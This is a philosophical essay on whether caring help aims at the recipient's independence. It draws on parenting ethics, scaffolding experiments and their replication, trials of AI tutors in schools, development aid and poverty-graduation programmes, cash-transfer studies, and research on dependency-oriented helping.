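Parents cannot literally give a child a maximally open future. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, doubt that anyone can count the options open to a future adult. They add that some good lives are available only to people who gave up others early. A child who trains intensively as a musician, for example, may lose the chance of other careers. Claudia Mills questions whether a maximally open future is desirable, since some options are immoral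 or otherwise worthless. Parents do not wrong a child, for instance, by leaving her unprepared for a career in fraud.

According to the encyclopedia's reply, a child needs enough autonomy to make reasonable choices about her life. She should be able to think and act for herself, and have a range of feasible and worthwhile options. This replaces a maximum with a threshold, and most writers who cite Feinberg seem to have a similar standard in mind.

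Millum finds the moderate version plausible but says Feinberg gives no argument for it. In one of Millum's cases, a sect admits only people who were baptized as infants, and a father turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter. In another, a mother takes a good job in a new city, where her son's school is adequate but has no music lessons. Both parents close off something their children might later have wanted, and it is hard to believe that either violates a right. Before we can say which options a parent must leave open, we need to know which ones matter, and we can't infer that from adult freedoms. Millum also thinks the example of the severed legs is misleading, because cutting off a baby's legs would wrong even a baby who was never going to walk.

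Millum's criticism hardly weakens the claim about care, which needs only the least disputed part of Feinberg's view, that children should be able to develop the capacity to run their own lives. Millum expects few philosophers to deny this. A parent can want a child to be self-directed without keeping every option open. The Amish father can raise his son to farm and still hope that the boy will decide for himself, at twenty, whether to stay. It is harder to say whether he can hope for this and also end the boy's schooling early. Some liberals think that growing up in a faith is a good way to acquire the steadiness that self-direction requires.

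### Three demands on a parent

Most of these arguments concern one task, preparing the child to take over. The philosopher Sara Ruddick thought mothers had three tasks, which Jean Keller sets out from Ruddick's 1989 book in *Rethinking Ruddick and the Ethnocentrism Critique of Maternal Thinking* (2010). A mother keeps her child alive, fosters the child's emotional, cognitive, sexual and social growth, and trains the child to be someone whom other people will accept and whom she herself can appreciate. Ruddick held that these aims define mothering.

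A parent's aims of keeping a child safe, helping her grow and teaching her to behave well often conflict. In one of Ruddick's examples, a child climbing a tree eagerly pushes a friend aside. Her mother could call her down before she falls, encourage her courage and skill, or tell her off for pushing. A scolding might teach the child some manners but spoil her pleasure in competing.

All three demands apply when a friend invites the boy with diabetes to sleep over. He would be safest at home, but he would learn more by going and injecting himself. If he goes, he may want to skip the injection so that the other boys don't see the needle. If his mother suggests that he do it in the bathroom, he gets his insulin and avoids the stares, but he may also conclude that diabetes is something to hide.

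A parent who holds a child back may therefore be responding to a different demand, such as keeping the child safe. A mother who won't let her twelve-year-old walk to the shop may be possessive, or she may be reacting to two shootings on the street that month. We can't treat holding a child back as evidence against care unless we know what the parent is afraid of.

María Lugones and Alison Bailey objected that Ruddick, a white, well-educated woman, had treated her own experience as that of mothers everywhere. *Constructing Maternal Thinking*, a review of her book, similarly criticizes her comparison of mothering with horse racing, because a jockey does much the same thing in England and Italy, while a mother raises only a few children, in one place and culture. Keller thinks the three aims can survive if the theory also describes how mothers in different circumstances pursue them.

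Ruddick herself conceded more to Eva Kittay, who said that Ruddick had written as if all children were "intact". Ruddick agreed that fostering a child's capacity for joy should be a primary ideal of mothering. Unlike the other ideals, joy doesn't depend on the child growing up.

### Childhood as more than preparation

In *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (2015), Gheaus traces the idea that children are unfinished adults back to Aristotle and counts Schapiro's account as a recent version. If childhood is just a predicament, a pill that turned a newborn into a competent adult overnight would be good for the child. Most parents would surely refuse it. Some would refuse because of what they themselves would miss, but others would say the child was losing something.

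The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions play and innocence as possible goods of childhood, and says that many writers believe children have a right to love. An eight-year-old who spends an afternoon damming a stream has spent it well, whether or not she learned anything about water. The encyclopedia also considers a terminally ill child who won't reach adulthood. She can still have an interest in learning things now, so her father might teach her chess in hospital even though it won't prepare her for adult life.

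Schapiro's defenders could answer that nobody can form a will of her own overnight, so the pill would produce someone with an adult body but no will of her own. That may be right about the pill, but it doesn't help with the dying girl. Someone who holds that care aims at independence can more easily concede the point, since independence need not be a parent's only aim. A parent who turned every afternoon into training would be promoting independence to the child's detriment.

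Human childhood is also unusually long. According to Gopnik, chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of seven, while people can't support themselves until at least fifteen, even in foraging societies. She suggests that early care protects a long period of learning and flexibility, and reports considerable evidence that children who go without that care have shorter childhoods. So independence can come too soon. A seven-year-old may cook her own dinner and get herself to school because a parent taught her well, or because her parent is never home.

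### What studies of parents have found

Psychologists have studied whether children do better when their parents promote autonomy, but they haven't always meant the same thing by the word. Soenens and colleagues (2007) asked Belgian adolescents how far their parents promoted independence, by encouraging them to manage without help, and how far they promoted self-direction, by letting them act on their own values and interests. The two were distinct. When the researchers considered both together, adolescents whose parents supported self-direction were better adjusted, while encouragement to be independent did not further predict adjustment.

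This finding fits the case of the disabled woman who directs her own assistants better than it fits Lewis's rule that a giver should work towards becoming unnecessary. But it doesn't show that independence is worthless. The participants were adolescents, who could already dress, feed themselves and catch a bus, and a study of five-year-olds might have different results.

Later work supports the same conclusion about self-direction. In a meta-analysis of studies from many countries, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) found that children tended to have higher well-being when their parents saw things from their point of view and gave them choices. Children whose parents controlled them through guilt or by withdrawing affection tended to have more psychological problems. Vigdal and Brønnick (2022) reviewed studies of "helicopter parenting", in which parents solve problems that their nearly grown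 children could solve themselves, and found that most of the studies linked it to anxiety and depression.

Nearly all the overparenting studies measured parents and children at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the overparenting or the child's anxiety came first. A student's anxiety may lead her to ring home every night and ask her mother to email the professor. A mother may also pass on a genetic tendency to worry, which could explain both her own hovering and her daughter's anxiety. And when an unhappy teenager rates both her own mood and her parents' behaviour, her mood may affect both answers. Following families over several years would help show which came first. A trial that taught some parents, chosen at random, to step back would be better still.

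Even a perfect study of this kind would measure how well children do, not whether their parents care about them. A devoted mother may be overprotective because she was brought up that way.

### Growing up and growing old

Locke compares parental authority to swaddling clothes, which "age and reason" loosen as a child grows. Much of a child's development comes with age. A girl who couldn't tie her shoelaces at four will have steadier fingers at six, whatever her father does. Teaching matters, but a child whose parent feeds her, talks to her and mostly doesn't interfere will usually become an independent adult.

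A child will also become the same kind of adult as her parents. Francis Schrag's 1977 article *The Child in the Moral Order* points out that most of the prominent ancient philosophers expected large and permanent differences in ability among grown men, and thought that society should reflect them. Plato and Aristotle therefore saw nothing unjust in a paternalistic society. After Locke and Kant, philosophers generally rejected this view and drew the important line between adults and children instead, which is convenient because nearly every child becomes an adult.

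Finally, parents grow old. A mother who gives her diabetic son his insulin can't still be doing it when he is seventy, so she has to think about who will. According to Gopnik, even in foraging societies many people live about twenty years past the end of their fertility. They spend part of that time looking after grandchildren and may later need care themselves. A daughter whose father once chose her pajamas may one day have to decide whether he should still drive. A carer who never aged or left would have no such deadline and no prospect of depending on the child in turn. Even the fathers who became kings in Locke's account died, and their children then had to accept an heir or elect someone else.

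## Teaching as help that is withdrawn

Nobody learns long division just by getting older, so a teacher can't rely on time, as parents partly can. Her help should also end. If a pupil gets every problem right with the teacher beside him and none without her, most people would say she hasn't taught him yet. Researchers can test this kind of help more easily than parenting, because they can remove a tutor after an hour and give the pupil an exam.

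### Making someone think for himself

In *The Socratic Method* (Nelson, 1929), a lecture from 1922, the German philosopher Leonard Nelson asks how education is possible at all. He thinks it should produce a person who judges and acts on his own insight and doesn't let outside influences decide for him. But a teacher is an outside influence, so it seems she must influence her pupil to resist influence. *External Assistance to Autonomy* (Ellerman, 2025) quotes the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who asked more bluntly how a teacher can "dragoon his pupil into thinking for himself". *Changing the Definition of Education* (Schaffar, 2013) traces the problem back to Kant, who asked in his lecture on education how to develop a child's sense of freedom in spite of restraint.

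Nelson answers that "outside influence" can mean either an outside stimulus, which prompts the pupil to think, or an outside determinant, which settles what he concludes. No mind develops without stimuli, so a teacher may prod her pupil as much as she likes, as long as she never gives him a ready-made judgment. Nelson rules out even an occasional helpful hint, and he faults Socrates for asking leading questions to which his pupils could only say yes. Yet he approves of pressing pupils to speak their minds, answer every counterquestion and give reasons for every assertion, which he calls the art of "forcing minds to freedom".

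Ryle replies that a teacher cannot impose initiative on anyone. He says we think she must only because we picture teaching as putting facts into pupils for them to repeat. She can instead show a pupil a method that he can then apply to new cases himself. A boy who has learned long division can divide 8,211 by 17 even if nobody has shown him that problem. Ryle's reply has become the standard answer to the paradox. It holds that the teacher sets up the conditions in which pupils do their own learning, and Ellerman extends it to help of every kind.

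That removes the contradiction, but it leaves the teacher with a good deal of power, since she chooses the conditions. In a note to the English text of Nelson's lecture, its editor objects that a question often implies the form of its answer. If a teacher asks whether the end of a poem is sad or merely resigned, her pupil will probably choose one of those two answers.

Nelson also limited his ban on hints to philosophy. He thought that pupils can do no more with historical facts than take note of them, and that lecturing on the principles of mathematics does no harm, because they become evident as soon as someone attends to them. So even Nelson would let a teacher say something about much of what schools teach, though she would still have to decide how much to say and when to stop.

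### Scaffolding step by step

In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how one tutor made these decisions. The tutor taught 30 children aged three, four and five to fit 21 blocks together into a pyramid, which they couldn't have built alone. The tutor left as much as possible to the child, tried words before anything else, and decided what to do next by whether the child had just succeeded or failed. Wood and his colleagues called this scaffolding, after the structure that builders put up and later take down.

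In *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), a talk he first gave to reading teachers in 2002, Wood sets out five levels of help, from the least controlling to the most:

1. The tutor makes a general remark, such as "You have a go."
2. She suggests something specific, such as looking for the next biggest blocks.
3. She makes the suggestion and also points.
4. She narrows the next step to a choice between two things.
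5. She does the next step herself while the child watches.

Researchers call a tutor's help "contingent" when she adjusts it to the child's successes and failures. She first finds out what the child can do alone, then gives the least help that might be enough. If he fails, she immediately increases her help by one level, and if he succeeds, she gives less the next time. Once she is only making general remarks, she can stop and let him continue on his own. Wood calls each move a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs.

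Some children do this without any training. Wood and his colleagues asked two six-year-olds whether they had enough money for an eraser costing 18 pence. The children had a ten-pence coin and some pennies. The boy counted the ten-pence coin as one and said they didn't have enough. The girl picked it up, said "This is 10," and counted on slowly through the pennies. When his turn came again, he started at ten and got to eighteen. The next day he could do a range of such tasks on his own. Nobody had asked the girl to teach him, and Wood noticed that she stepped back after starting him off.

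Wood thinks stepping back is one of the hardest parts of teaching. He remembers Bruner showing students a film of babies straining to reach things before their muscles were strong enough. The students sat on the edge of their seats, wanting to put the object into the baby's hand. Wood suspects teachers of young children are exhausted at the end of the day partly because they have spent it holding back. Mrs Fidget never held back from helping her family, though they were asking her to.

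### Whether adjusting the help makes a difference

The 1976 paper described a tutor at work and had no comparison group. Two years later, Wood and two other colleagues ran an experiment that divided 32 children among four kinds of teaching. The tutor gave one group contingent help, showed a second what to do, only talked to a third, and switched between showing and talking with a fourth. The eight children who had contingent help did far better than the others. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, gives the effects as more than three standard deviations. With differences that large, a child from the contingent group would beat a child from another group about 99 times in 100, which is hard to believe of any way of teaching children to build with blocks.

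In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and found that children given contingent help did no better on their own afterwards than the others. According to Hendrick, the three comparison groups performed much as their counterparts had in 1978. The unusual result came from the eight children given contingent help in the original study, who had also tried the puzzle far more often than the children in the new one. They may simply have been eager.

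In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says that whether scaffolding works depends on timing and fine-tuning, and that it is much more complex than the step-by-step plan teachers received. She also suspects that many three-year-olds couldn't attend to the puzzle and the tutor for long enough. She told Hendrick that "some moments of well-intended help are not help but control". A tutor who must give more help after every failure can easily take over from a child who only needed another minute.

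Results from classrooms don't support the rule much better. In *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*, Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015) studied 30 Dutch teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15 during five lessons on the European Union. They trained 17 of the teachers to find out what a group understood, check that diagnosis, help, and then check what the pupils had learned. They coded the teachers' conversations with small groups in sets of three turns. One teacher asked what "internal market" meant, and a pupil said that it had to do with the market on Sunday. Asking him next to relate the term to the European Union and trade counted as contingent help, because it gave him more help after a poor answer, whereas telling him to carry on working did not.

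The training raised the share of contingent exchanges from 43 to 87 percent among the trained teachers, while the share hardly changed among the others. By the end, the trained teachers also left each group alone for about nine minutes at a time, up from five at the start. But pupils with more contingent teachers did not gain more on either test.

The multiple-choice test showed a difference only when the researchers adjusted for how hard pupils said they had worked. Pupils then learned more from less contingent help if teachers came round often, and more from contingent help if groups worked alone for long stretches. This pattern only just reached statistical significance, and the other test didn't show it. The help may also have affected how hard pupils worked, which makes the adjustment difficult to interpret. The researchers suggest that badly fitted help leaves pupils with a shallow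 understanding, so they keep needing more of it. If so, such help works as long as it continues, and a teacher who is always available may never notice the problem.

Pupils did prefer contingent help. The researchers think the pupils may have felt that the teacher took their ideas seriously. This matters for understanding what it is like to be cared for, regardless of how the help affects marks.

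### Taking the help away

All the pupils in these studies had a teacher who was trying to teach them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a helper will simply supply the answer, so that help can replace a pupil's effort. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without any help. During practice, one group could use GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot that would answer whatever they asked. Another could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbook and notes.

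During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those with the textbook, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. Judging by the practice scores alone, the textbook students would have seemed to be learning least.

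So hints prevented the harm, but a very large improvement in practice produced no visible gain in the exam. The two chatbots also differed in more than how readily they gave answers, since only GPT Tutor drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems. The trial lasted only four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, so we can't tell from it what several years of such help would do.

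Later trials confirm that people's work with help is a poor guide to what they can do without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI helped people do better in mathematics and reading, but they gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work alone. In a university course on proofs, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) compared 75 students given early access to an AI system with 78 who had to wait. The early group scored about two and a half points higher on homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70 and the others 71.5, a difference small enough to be chance.

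Not every trial found that the benefit disappears. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while they studied scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test, and some of the gain remained a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of the first gain may not have been learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a small trial by Google and the education company Eedi, used a model built for teaching. Pupils who used it solved 66 percent of new problems on later topics, against 61 percent for pupils who had only human tutors. The tutors praised the model's questions for making pupils think.

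In *StudentBench* (2026), a trial with 2,383 students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, where "equivalent" meant differing by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. A typical effect in education trials is about a tenth of a standard deviation, according to a survey that *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* cites, so the trial could have missed a difference that teachers would care about.

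These studies differ in subject, age and software, and they don't yield a single estimate. But they do make it hard to argue that help from a machine always weakens people. The effect seems to depend on whether the pupil still does the thinking while the help is there.

Withdrawing help, though, is a better test of whether the help worked than of whether the helper cares. A tired father who loves his son but gives him the answers to his algebra may do the boy as much harm as GPT Base would. GPT Tutor gives hints because its designers set it up to, and we needn't suppose it cares about anyone. As Mayeroff's view suggests, we learn more about a helper's care from whether they check that the help is working. The father could ask his son to do one problem alone on Saturday, and change how he helps if the boy can't do it. He can't rely on the boy's own sense of how much he has learned, because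 the students who used AI in the Turkish trial overestimated how much they had learned.

### Rancière and the ignorant schoolmaster

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière would object to scaffolding even if it worked. *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987) is about Joseph Jacotot, an exiled French teacher who began lecturing at Louvain in 1818. Many of his students knew no French, and he knew no Flemish. He had them get a bilingual edition of the French novel *Télémaque* and asked them, through an interpreter, to learn the French text by comparing it with the translation. When he later asked them to write in French about what they had read, they did it far better than he had expected, even though he had explained nothing to them.

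Rancière concludes that a master who explains a book to a pupil also teaches him that he couldn't have understood it without a master. The master promises that the pupil will be his equal one day, but there is always another lesson that only the master understands, so the master keeps renewing the gap he claims to be closing. Rancière wants teachers to start by assuming that everyone is equally intelligent and see what people can do on that assumption. Jacotot still made his students work and checked that they had paid attention, but he left them to understand the material themselves.

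Some of the evidence supports Rancière. Contingent tutoring requires an expert who keeps measuring how far behind the child is, and in the large replication it brought no benefit. The Turkish students who had a textbook and nobody to explain it did as well in the exam as those with a carefully designed tutor. Wood himself says that some children make extraordinary progress with far from ideal teaching, and he doubts that a species could have survived if it learned only from perfect tutors.

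But every child in the replication had some instruction, so the results don't show that children learn as well without it. The children whose tutor simply showed them what to do, which is nearly the opposite of Jacotot's method, did no worse than the rest. Jacotot's students also had more help than the story suggests. They were adults who could read, and they had the support of a Flemish translation of every French sentence.

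Wood gives a more serious reason for doubt. Children who know less and struggle more are, on average, less likely to ask for help when they need it, and they make less use of the help they get. So a teacher who assumes that all her pupils can manage and waits for them to ask, perhaps believing that this respects them, will tend to miss the ones who can't manage.

None of these trials measured whether pupils come to believe that they need a master, which is what worries Rancière most. The overconfident students in Turkey had, if anything, the opposite problem, since they relied on the chatbot but thought they were doing well by themselves.

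Part of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish equal status from equal ability. A teacher can treat a nine-year-old girl as her equal in status and still know that the girl can't do fractions. She aims at ability because the girl lacks it, while their equal status existed before the first lesson. If she aims only to bring the girl to a certain level, the lessons end when the girl reaches it, and the teacher stops renewing the gap between them. Rancière's charge is much harder to answer when the master alone decides what counts as enough, because he can always add another book to the list, and he has a reason to if he likes being the one who explains.

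### Where the pupil is and how far he can get

A teacher can reduce her help at the right moment only if she knows how far along her pupil is. This was hard to tell even with a puzzle of 21 blocks. Wood, who designed the puzzle, had watched more than 600 children work on it and still saw some build it in ways he had never imagined. He once thought the timing of help was straightforward, but by 2002 he no longer believed that anyone could say in advance how long to let a learner struggle. When he and Heather Wood programmed a computer tutor, they avoided this problem by letting children decide when to ask for help, but some children don't ask.

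There is some evidence that pupils learn more when teaching is matched to their current level. In a later trial that Hamsa Bastani describes in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, all the students had the same AI tutor, but for some of them the software tailored the order of the questions to each student. The tailored order raised their final exam scores by about 0.15 standard deviations.

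The teacher also needs a task that her pupil can master, and Wood insists that learners should succeed most of the time. Suppose she tries to teach the pyramid to a child of eighteen months. He can't follow a hint, so she points. When that fails, she offers him a choice of two blocks, and when that fails too, she fits the pieces together herself. The rule tells her to step back after he succeeds. Since he never does, she can follow the rule correctly every day and still build every pyramid herself, unless she changes the task.

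## Development aid, trusteeship and who decides when the dependent is ready

Aid agencies, like teachers, promise to help people help themselves. President Truman described American aid to poor countries this way when he launched it in 1949, and Ellerman notes that the charity Oxfam has described its main aim in almost the same words. But a tutor's lesson ends after an hour, while some countries have received aid for more than sixty years. An agency with a budget to spend and staff to pay has reasons to keep helping even if no one is learning to manage without it.

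### Help that overrides and help that undercuts

David Ellerman took up this problem in a World Bank working paper, *Helping people help themselves* (2001). He asked how an outsider can assist people who are acting for themselves without taking over from them, which is the teaching paradox applied to whole countries. He developed his answer in a book and then in the 2025 paper, where he extends it to doctors, managers and social workers. A helper can override people's will by telling them what to do and rewarding them for doing it, which he calls social engineering. Or she can undercut it by giving so freely that they have less reason to act for themselves, which he calls benevolent aid. Helpers usually override people's will on purpose, but they often undercut it without meaning to.

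Ellerman's main example of overriding is the conditional loan, which he discusses in a chapter of *Capacity for Development*, edited by Fukuda-Parr, Lopes and Malik (2002). Suppose a lender offers a government $200 million if parliament passes a modern bankruptcy law by June. Parliament meets the deadline and the government gets the money. Five years later, most judges still don't know how to apply the law, and few creditors go to court. Ellerman compares such reforms to icebergs, because the law is the small visible part and the habits people would have to change lie below the surface. He thinks lenders tend to respond to these failures by drafting tougher conditions.

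Some conditions on aid do work. If a government abolishes a tariff to get a loan, importers will readily stop paying the tariff. But no government can order people to trust the courts, and one that passed a law to reform them only for the money has little reason to keep trying to earn that trust after the money arrives.

Ellerman's example of undercutting is the social fund. A central government sets up a new agency, usually with foreign money, to pay for small projects such as schools, wells and clinics, which villagers choose from a menu. The agency bypasses local councils, which may be slow or corrupt. Supporters say that poor people quickly get what they ask for. Critics, including Ellerman, reply that villagers get practice only at applying for grants and that the fund does nothing to improve the councils.

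He also objects that supporters measure the funds' success by comparing villages that received a grant with similar villages that received nothing. A village with a new well will usually look better than one without, so he thinks the fair comparison is with a village that spent the same money in the best alternative way.

Even the Marshall Plan, which Ellerman counts as a bright spot, worried one of its architects, Robert Marjolin. He wrote in a 1952 memo that European governments' ability to call on American aid whenever they ran short was "a factor destructive of willpower". The aid soon wound down, partly because the United States was paying for a war in Korea.

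A helper can also override and undercut at once. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a model town near Chicago for his workers and provided what he took to be all the necessities of life. In 1894, after he had cut their wages but not their rents, they went on strike. The reformer Jane Addams compared him to King Lear. According to Ellerman, she thought Pullman had judged his workers' needs by his own wishes and overlooked their need to run their own lives.

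Ellerman thinks help must be indirect to avoid both faults. He borrows an example in which a father has ten minutes to teach his child English words. If the father explains meanings, she may learn a dozen words. If he shows her how to use a dictionary, she learns no words in that time, but she can look up any word she meets for the rest of her life.

An aid agency can back what people have already decided to do. It might match the money a village raises for a well, since a village that has raised half the cost presumably wants the well, or it might pay for the later stages of a project after the village has paid for the first. Ellerman's chapter likens this to an insurance deductible, which gives a driver a reason to be careful. Ellerman also thinks helpers should start from the institutions people already have, however flawed. He would rather have local staff do a job poorly at first, provided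 they can learn from it, than have foreigners do it well for them.

Matching works for people who have something to contribute. A landless widow who begs for food has nothing to contribute, so an agency that helps only those who pay first will never reach her.

Ellerman takes one of his standards from John Stuart Mill, who welcomed philanthropy unless it dispensed with self-help "by substituting itself for the person's own labour, skill, and prudence". Researchers can test whether a programme meets this standard by studying what happens to people's own efforts. Ellerman also quotes Kant, who called fatherly government "the worst conceivable despotism" because its subjects must wait for the ruler to judge what should make them happy, and then rely on him being kind enough to want it for them. Evidence about a programme's effects can't settle Kant's objection. He would still call a fatherly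 government despotic if it made everyone rich and energetic, although it would then pass Mill's test.

### Two years of help for the poorest

The Bangladeshi organization BRAC started a programme in 2002 for people like the widow. It gives each woman her choice of a cow, some goats or the stock for a small shop. She also gets training, help with saving and health care, frequent visits from a caseworker, and a small allowance so that she needn't go hungry or sell what she was given. After about two years the help stops, and BRAC says she has "graduated".

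Ellerman should approve of this programme's end date. But the woman gets a large gift because she is poor, without contributing anything herself. In *Helping People Help Themselves*, a summary of his 2005 book, he lists the principle that help must not come as a benevolent gift that creates dependency. If he is right about gifts, we would expect many of these women to work less or need more help once the caseworker leaves.

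*A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of versions of the programme on 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. In most places, villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, staff checked the households ranked poorest, and the researchers randomly chose which of those to help. On average, the programme cost about as much per household as the household consumed in a year.

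When the help ended, the households that had been offered it were consuming about 5 percent more than the others, and the gap was just as large a year later. They also had more savings and more animals. Adults in these households worked 17.5 minutes a day more than adults in the others at the end of the programme, and 11 minutes more a year later, mostly on livestock and crops. On this evidence the programme passes Mill's test, since the gift led people to work more.

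Women had more say in household decisions at the end of the programme, but a year later the researchers could no longer detect a difference. In Honduras most households chose chickens, many of which died of disease, and participating families ended up with fewer assets than families that had received nothing. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that benefits exceeded costs in the other five countries, but only by assuming that the gains in consumption would continue indefinitely.

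Researchers have since returned to three of the places where the programme ran. In *Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program* (2020), Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma report on the Indian households ten years after the gift. Families offered the programme earned $680 a month, adjusted for local prices, while those not offered it earned $497. Only about half of the families offered the programme accepted, so the effect on those who took part was probably larger.

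These families' sources of income had also changed. At first they were better off mainly because they owned the animals. By the third year they had started small businesses, and by the tenth, much of their advantage came from wages that relatives earned in distant cities. Most participants had chosen livestock, and their business training had been about earning money from it, so like the child with the dictionary, they had gone well beyond what they were taught.

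In Ethiopia the advantage shrank. *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia* (Barker, Karlan and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants consumed 18 percent more than nonparticipants after three years but only 9 percent more after seven. Participants had not slipped back; nonparticipants had caught up, and the share of their households in which everyone got enough to eat every day had risen from 34 to 83 percent since the start. The programme seems to have brought people sooner to a point that many would have reached anyway.

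The longest study, *Initial Evidence on the Intergenerational Effects of the Ultra-Poor Graduation Program* (Ahmed, Burgess and colleagues, 2026), traced more than 9,000 people in Bangladesh who had been children when the programme began 17 years earlier. Twenty-six percent of the 16- and 17-year-old girls from programme areas already had a child, compared with 35 percent of those from other areas. Daughters were also more likely to earn and save, though the programme did little for their schooling. *Ultra-poor graduation program delays teen motherhood and boosts savings for girls* (Sulaiman, 2025) adds that the original households still consumed more and owned more livestock. About a quarter of the comparison group had joined the programme after 2011, so these figures may understate its effects.

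*Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver* (Leight, Gilligan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a cheaper programme in rural Ethiopia, with smaller transfers and lighter support. Savings and income from livestock rose modestly, but consumption did not. For people this poor, too little help may be a bigger obstacle to supporting themselves than too much, even if a smaller gift might do less damage to their initiative.

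These trials contradict Ellerman on gifts. Giving a very poor woman a cow because she is poor, and asking for nothing in return, does not generally make her dependent. The trials don't test his warning about relief that goes on for decades, since he accepts short-term relief and two years is fairly short. They also don't test Marjolin's fear that a finance ministry slackens when it can count on foreign money. Ellerman's complaint about social funds applies here too, because the comparison households in the six countries got no programme, so the trials don't rule out that some other use of the money would have helped more.

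### Whether cash makes people work less

Monthly cash looks more like the aid that Ellerman warns against, since recipients have no cow to look after and nobody checks on their progress. The basic economic model supports him. According to *The Effects of Cash Transfers on Adult Labor Market Outcomes*, it predicts that adults who receive an unexpected windfall will work and earn less.

In poorer countries, giving people cash generally doesn't discourage them from working. *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee and co-authors, 2017) reanalysed seven trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that cash discouraged work. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes that gave people money without conditions. On average, the money made people more likely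 to work, while its effect on their hours was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One explanation is that people need money to start working, whether for the bus into town to look for a job or for the capital to open a stall.

The best evidence on Ellerman's side comes from a US trial described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month and another 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payments were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked one to two hours less a week. They spent much of the extra time on leisure and did not end up in better jobs.

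Smaller American trials give a different impression. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) covers 30 randomized pilots with published results on employment. On average, the pilots raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 gave the income to 500 or more people, so most of these results are imprecise.

An American who receives payments and works an hour and a half less each week has not necessarily become dependent. If she would rather spend the time with her sister, the money has given her more self-direction, and a donor who gave it for that purpose has little reason to complain. A donor who wanted her to be independent has more reason to worry, because the payments stopped after three years.

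Most studies of cash transfers in poorer countries followed people for one to four years. They are good evidence that receiving cash doesn't quickly make people idle, but they can't show what happens to someone who grows up with the payments and has never had to plan for life without them.

### What the form of help reveals

These trials offer little evidence about why people help, a question the Israeli psychologist Arie Nadler has studied more directly. He distinguishes dependency-oriented help, which provides a full solution, from autonomy-oriented help, which provides the tools to find one. If a classmate is stuck on an equation, telling her that the answer is seven is dependency-oriented, while showing her how to move the terms around is autonomy-oriented.

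In a 2002 article, Nadler argued that groups use help to maintain or challenge their positions. When a higher-status group gives solutions to a lower-status group, it displays its superiority and keeps the other group dependent. On his theory, the higher-status group has most reason to do this when its position is no longer secure.

Nadler and two colleagues tested part of this theory in experiments published in 2009. People who identified strongly with their own group gave more help to a rival group when it threatened their group's standing. Need alone would not explain this, since a rival that is catching up probably needs less help than before. The researchers called this defensive helping, and they found less of it when people thought of both groups as part of a larger one.

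A Canadian experiment that Lynne Jackson and Victoria Esses published in 2000 shows how threat affects the kind of help people favour. Some participants read an article about immigrants who were doing well in a difficult job market. They were less willing than other participants to support help that would empower immigrants to succeed by their own efforts, but just as willing to support direct assistance.

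People also hand over full solutions more innocently, because they doubt the other person's ability. In experiments from 2014, Nadler and Lily Chernyak-Hai found that people tended to attribute a low-status person's request for help to a lack of ability and to offer the answer. When a high-status person asked, they were more likely to see someone keen to learn, and they offered tools for working out the answer. A helper who makes these assumptions may wish the low-status person well and still keep him dependent.

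Giving someone a full solution is, on its own, weak evidence of a wish to dominate, because it may only reflect a low opinion of the recipient's ability. We learn more by watching whether the help changes when the helper's position does. If I used to show you how to solve algebra problems, but just give you the answers now that you have started to beat me at algebra, I am probably protecting my position, since your improvement is no reason to think less of your ability.

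Recipients seem to notice that accepting help can mean accepting a lower status. In studies that Nadler and Samer Halabi published in 2006, Arab Israelis were less willing to accept help from Jewish Israelis when they thought the difference in status between the two groups could change.

Most of these experiments involved brief encounters with little at stake, and people may behave differently towards someone they have raised. The results support the claim that aiming at a dependent's independence is a sign of genuine care, but only for helpers who stand to lose if the person they help succeeds.

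### Guardians who promised independence

Colonial rulers stood to lose a great deal if their subjects became independent. Mill, whose test for philanthropy Ellerman borrows, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. He excluded from this rule children and whole peoples he considered immature. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, provided it aims at their improvement and achieves it. He had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and the company governed much of India for most of that time.

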